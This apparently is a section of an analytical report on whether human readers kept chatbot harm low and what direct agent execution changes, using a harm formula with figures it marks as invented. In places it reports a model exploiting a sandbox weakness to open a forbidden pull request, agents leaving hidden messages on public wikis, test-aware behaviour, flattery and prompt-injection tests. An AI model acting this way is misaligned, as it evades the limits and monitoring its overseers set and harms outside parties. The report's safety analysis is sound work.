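Lemkin and Shambaugh encountered the agents in ordinary use, and in both cases the harmful action was plain to anyone who read it. The cases where the activity was too scattered or too extensive to read came from tests. Agents may behave differently in tests, but testers are also better placed to find such activity because they keep full logs and have a reason to search them. A business whose agent causes harm through a long series of harmless-looking steps may never connect them. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

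## How much of chat's low harm rate was due to the reader

Published incidents can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed. Chat's good record is uncertain for the same reason. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and few have reported severe harm. Perhaps the models seldom wrote anything dangerous, perhaps they often did and readers kept it from causing harm, or perhaps harm occurred and nobody counted it.

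### What the chat record measures

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. There are about a dozen coordinated lawsuits over ChatGPT in California. This tiny ratio of lawsuits to users can understate the rate of harm, because before anyone sues, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to a chatbot and find a lawyer. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent letter may never learn that a model wrote it. Bengio and colleagues consider scams and blackmail with AI-generated content well documented, but say that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

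People who come to believe something false have little reason to report it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had supported, and most of these users still held the belief. The researchers also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so they could not count harm to those users' victims.

In a refusal test, a developer sends a model plainly harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. The score doesn't measure how often honest requests go wrong, such as a request to free up disk space, which no model should refuse. It also reveals little about harmful requests that look ordinary. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click a link. The malicious content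 is on the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Test scores can also be too high because models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now do so more often. Even an accurate score covers only text. In matched tests, some models refused a request in chat but carried it out with tools.

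User ratings measure whether people liked a reply. Sharma and colleagues found above-average ratings for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. They also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer so that developers can use its scores to train a chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. Replies that took over the user's judgement were about as common among those selected as among all the replies generated. Although the model had been trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, its scores did little to discourage this harm. User ratings can also make a chatbot look worse than it is, since someone who wanted help with a fraud will mark down a refusal.

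### One harm rate, many possible models

Even a perfect count of harms would not show how safe the models were. The formula for harm in chat, *p* × *a* × (1 − *d*), gives a low result if the model seldom writes anything harmful (low *p*), if people seldom act on what it writes (low *a*), or if readers catch the faults (high *d*).

Suppose chat causes one harm per 100,000 outputs, and people set out to act on a fifth of the harmful ones. Both figures are invented. If readers catch 90% of the harmful outputs they set out to act on, then

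*p* = 0.00001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0005,

or one harmful output in 2,000. If software carried out every output without a check, there would be 50 harms per 100,000 outputs, fifty times as many as in chat.

Now suppose readers catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. Then

*p* = 0.00001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.864) ≈ 0.000058,

or one harmful output in about 17,000. Direct execution would cause about six times as much harm as chat. The table keeps the harm rate in chat at one in 100,000 and varies the other figures.

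| Harmful outputs acted on (*a*) | Of these, caught (*d*) | Harmful outputs (*p*) | Harm under direct execution, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 50 times |
| 20% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 20% | 13.6% | 1 in 17,000 | 5.8 times |
| 20% | 0% | 1 in 20,000 | 5 times |
| 100% | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 100% | 13.6% | 1 in 86,000 | 1.2 times |

When people act on only a fifth of harmful chat outputs, direct execution causes five times as much harm even if readers never catch anything, because it also carries out the four fifths that people would have left unused. With weak readers, nearly all of the sixfold rise in harm comes from people no longer choosing which outputs to use. For a task that people want done either way, removing weak readers raises harm by only about 16%.

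The same uncertainty affects how good an automatic check has to be. The classifier in Anthropic's study blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A check that good would leave 5.5 harms per 100,000 outputs if readers had been catching 90% of harmful outputs, and 0.64 if they had been catching 13.6%. Replacing the reader with the classifier would therefore make people either slightly less safe than they were in chat or much safer, depending on a catch rate that nobody has measured.

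*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of finished work in which two systems' accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The 76% figure alone doesn't show how much people contributed to it.

### Strong readers or safe models

Critics of direct execution often say that readers kept chat safe. People on both sides of the debate also say that users hardly check what a model gives them. Each claim is plausible, but the second weakens the first. If readers hardly check, they can't have caught many harmful outputs, so a low harm rate is better evidence that the models produced few. With the invented figures, assuming weak readers instead of strong ones makes the models look nearly nine times safer.

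A critic who cites users carelessly approving actions as evidence that they are overwhelmed also weakens the case that removing human review is dangerous. A company that cites the same behavior to promote an auto-approve mode can't also count human review as a strong safeguard in its other products.

Both claims could still be true if readers protected people mostly by not acting on what the chatbot wrote. Someone who never sends the angry letter a chatbot wrote for her avoids the harm without checking anything. Readers might also miss most faults but catch the worst ones, which would still prevent a lot of harm.

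The 13.6% also comes from a different setting. The testers approved prompts in a project that wasn't theirs, while a chat user has to copy a command and run it herself. The puzzle and diagnosis experiments are closer to chat, and their participants caught between a fifth and roughly half of the errors. With a catch rate of 50%, the estimated rise under direct execution is tenfold.

Readers who tried harder wouldn't necessarily catch most errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault.

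### Other reasons for a low harm rate

Much of what people ask chatbots could hardly cause severe harm. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that by July 2025 more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, according to National Review.

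The mix of requests alone could make agents look far more dangerous than chat. If one programming reply in 2,000 were harmful and no other replies were, about one in 48,000 of all chat replies would be harmful. An agent that only did programming would then have a *p* about 24 times chat's, even with the same model.

But private use isn't always low-stakes, since a wrong answer about a medicine can do more damage than one about a spreadsheet. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that 55% to 64% were personal, and that health and wellness was a common topic in these conversations in all four countries.

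Earlier models may also have done little harm because they weren't capable of much. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. A user couldn't have told from this good behaviour whether a model respected the limit or just couldn't get past it.

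Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued in 2024 that information about biological weapons was easy to find, and that the hard parts were getting materials and growing cultures in a laboratory. This reason for a low harm rate may be weakening. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

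Providers also look for misuse themselves. OpenAI monitors chats with automated tools and human reviewers, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and covert influence campaigns, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. The readers in these networks wanted the harmful result, so the provider deserves the credit for stopping them. OpenAI gives few details of how it flags accounts, so outsiders can't estimate how many it misses. Providers can continue this kind of monitoring when a model acts directly.

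Other defences stop some of the harm that gets past the reader. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses the best defences against phishing, whoever wrote the message. If such defences stop four in five of the harmful things people do with a chatbot's help, then one harm per 100,000 outputs means that five harmful actions per 100,000 got past the reader. Harm would still rise by the same factor under direct execution if the defences still stopped four in five. But they might not keep up with a faster pace. For example, a bank employee who phones customers about odd payments could not check 300 of them in a minute.

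Under-reporting works differently, because the harm occurred but was not counted. If people report only one severe harm in 20, a reported rate of one in 100,000 means a true rate of one in 5,000. In the example where people act on a fifth of harmful outputs, *p* is then one in 100 with strong readers and about one in 860 with weak ones. Direct execution still multiplies the rate of harm by fifty or by about six, but the starting rate is 20 times higher than reported.

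### The case that the models were mostly safe

Some differences in safety can't come from readers. In prompt-injection tests Anthropic commissioned, recent Claude models resisted far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even with no person or automatic check to block them. The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering while its users stayed largely the same. Training changes what models do, and developers have spent years training them to avoid harm.

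More recently, OpenAI reported that its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. After the company trained the model to remember them, it followed them for longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without specifying where and how people will use it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, holds that protection sometimes belongs in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material.

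*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people use it, with work on frontier AI, which typically looks at a model apart from any particular use. It calls the first "downstream" safety and the second "upstream". Chat's harm rate is downstream evidence because it describes a model together with its readers, its filters and the requests people happened to make. The prompt-injection tests are closer to upstream evidence, and they suggest that some models have safe dispositions of their own, at least against that kind of attack.

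### Readers as a source of reports

Readers also told developers what was going wrong. OpenAI began letting developers use GPT-3 in June 2020, and about two years later it said that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. It also said that actual misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

Some reports reach the public as well as the developer. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses posts on an internet forum as evidence of ChatGPT's effects on society. The posts cover error messages and invented facts, as well as the chatbot's use for therapy and companionship. Forum users aren't typical of all users, and a person who believes a false answer won't post about it. Still, readers' complaints exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

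This signal weakens when nobody reads the outputs. An agent's user may see only a notice that the task is finished, and a person the agent harmed may never have heard of it. In September 2026 OpenAI was notifying outside organisations its agents might have affected, and their number later passed 100, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Some agents had altered public wiki pages to leave messages for one another, and people later had to clean up the pages. OpenAI found these cases by reviewing its own records.

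Those records are a partial replacement. An agent's log can show every command, whereas a chat user who throws away a bad reply usually tells nobody. With a good monitoring system, a developer could learn of more failures than readers reported. But a log of 52 deleted accounts doesn't show that the manager wanted only 40 of them deleted. Someone who knows what she wanted has to check the result, and may not do so until a customer complains.

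### Learning from deployment

Developers have used these reports to justify *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models in steps and improving safeguards after seeing how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* compares two views of how AI develops. If a dangerous system were to arrive in one sudden leap, people could learn little about it from weaker systems, and the main way to prepare would be to treat today's models with more caution than they seem to need. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, people can learn to make the next one safe by studying the current one. OpenAI now holds the second view, though it says lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

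OpenAI's experience with the long-running model that left its sandbox supports the case for deployment. The company's existing tests had not exposed the behaviour, but limited internal use did. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. Critics who want more testing before release have to explain how those tests would find behaviour nobody has thought of.

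Critics can reply that some effects of deployment can't be undone. OpenAI closed the unauthorised pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, but a leaked password would have spread the same way. People outside the company also bear some of the risk without agreeing to it.

In its post, OpenAI presents its decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of the caution that suits a world of sudden leaps. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. He objected to OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 decision more than to releasing models in steps.

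A developer also learns from monitored deployment only about the places it monitors. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. The same day, it linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. The break-in came from a hacking test rather than the internal deployment, so OpenAI's statement about that deployment may well have been true.

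Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Chat eased this dilemma because readers could often reject bad outputs and report them. What developers learned from chat about invented facts and flattery probably still applies to agents, but what they learned about how much harm an error causes may not, because in chat the harm also depended on the reader.

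### Data that would separate the explanations

Records of what readers edit or reject would help most, because they would show how many harmful outputs people caught. If readers catch a share *d* of the harmful outputs they set out to act on, there are *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) catches for each harm. That is nine catches for every harm at a catch rate of 90%, and about one catch for every six harms at 13.6%. A developer who could count both catches and harms could therefore calculate the catch rate without knowing *p* or *a*.

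Chat leaves few such records because people edit and run its suggestions in other programs, but software for agents can keep them. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of Claude Code sessions between mid-May and early August 2026, according to Anthropic. Some of those blocks will have been false alarms, and some edits by readers only change the style, so independent reviewers would have to judge which rejected proposals were dangerous. Even then, the logs wouldn't show how closely people read. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, notes that someone who does nothing on screen may be thinking hard, and someone who clicks a lot may be checking very little.

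A randomized trial of approval modes would measure what a reader adds. Yan cites an analysis of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, which found that current systems often make users choose between repeatedly approving actions and trusting an opaque automatic review. Researchers could assign volunteers to each of these modes and give a third group agents that run without either kind of review. The third group's agents would work in a sealed copy of each volunteer's project, where mistakes can't affect anyone else.

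People would use the agents for work they wanted done, so *a* would be close to one. Suppose each group's agents produced 500,000 outputs and the group with human approval had five harms. The group without approval would have about 50 if readers catch 90% of harms, but only about six if they catch 13.6%. A trial of that size could distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 13.6% one, but not 13.6% from zero.

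Researchers would also need to compare the same model in chat and in agent use, with similar people making similar requests. Otherwise, a new model or riskier tasks could explain a rise in harm. They would need to record when a person stepped in, because people are still involved in the work of deployed agents. In a study of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

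Developers could start by taking real chat requests, with users' permission, and giving the same model simulated tools to act on them. They could then compare the model's actions with its original reply and with what the user did next. OpenAI's replays of its long-running model were similar. In those replays, the model didn't always try the same thing twice, so each request would need many runs.
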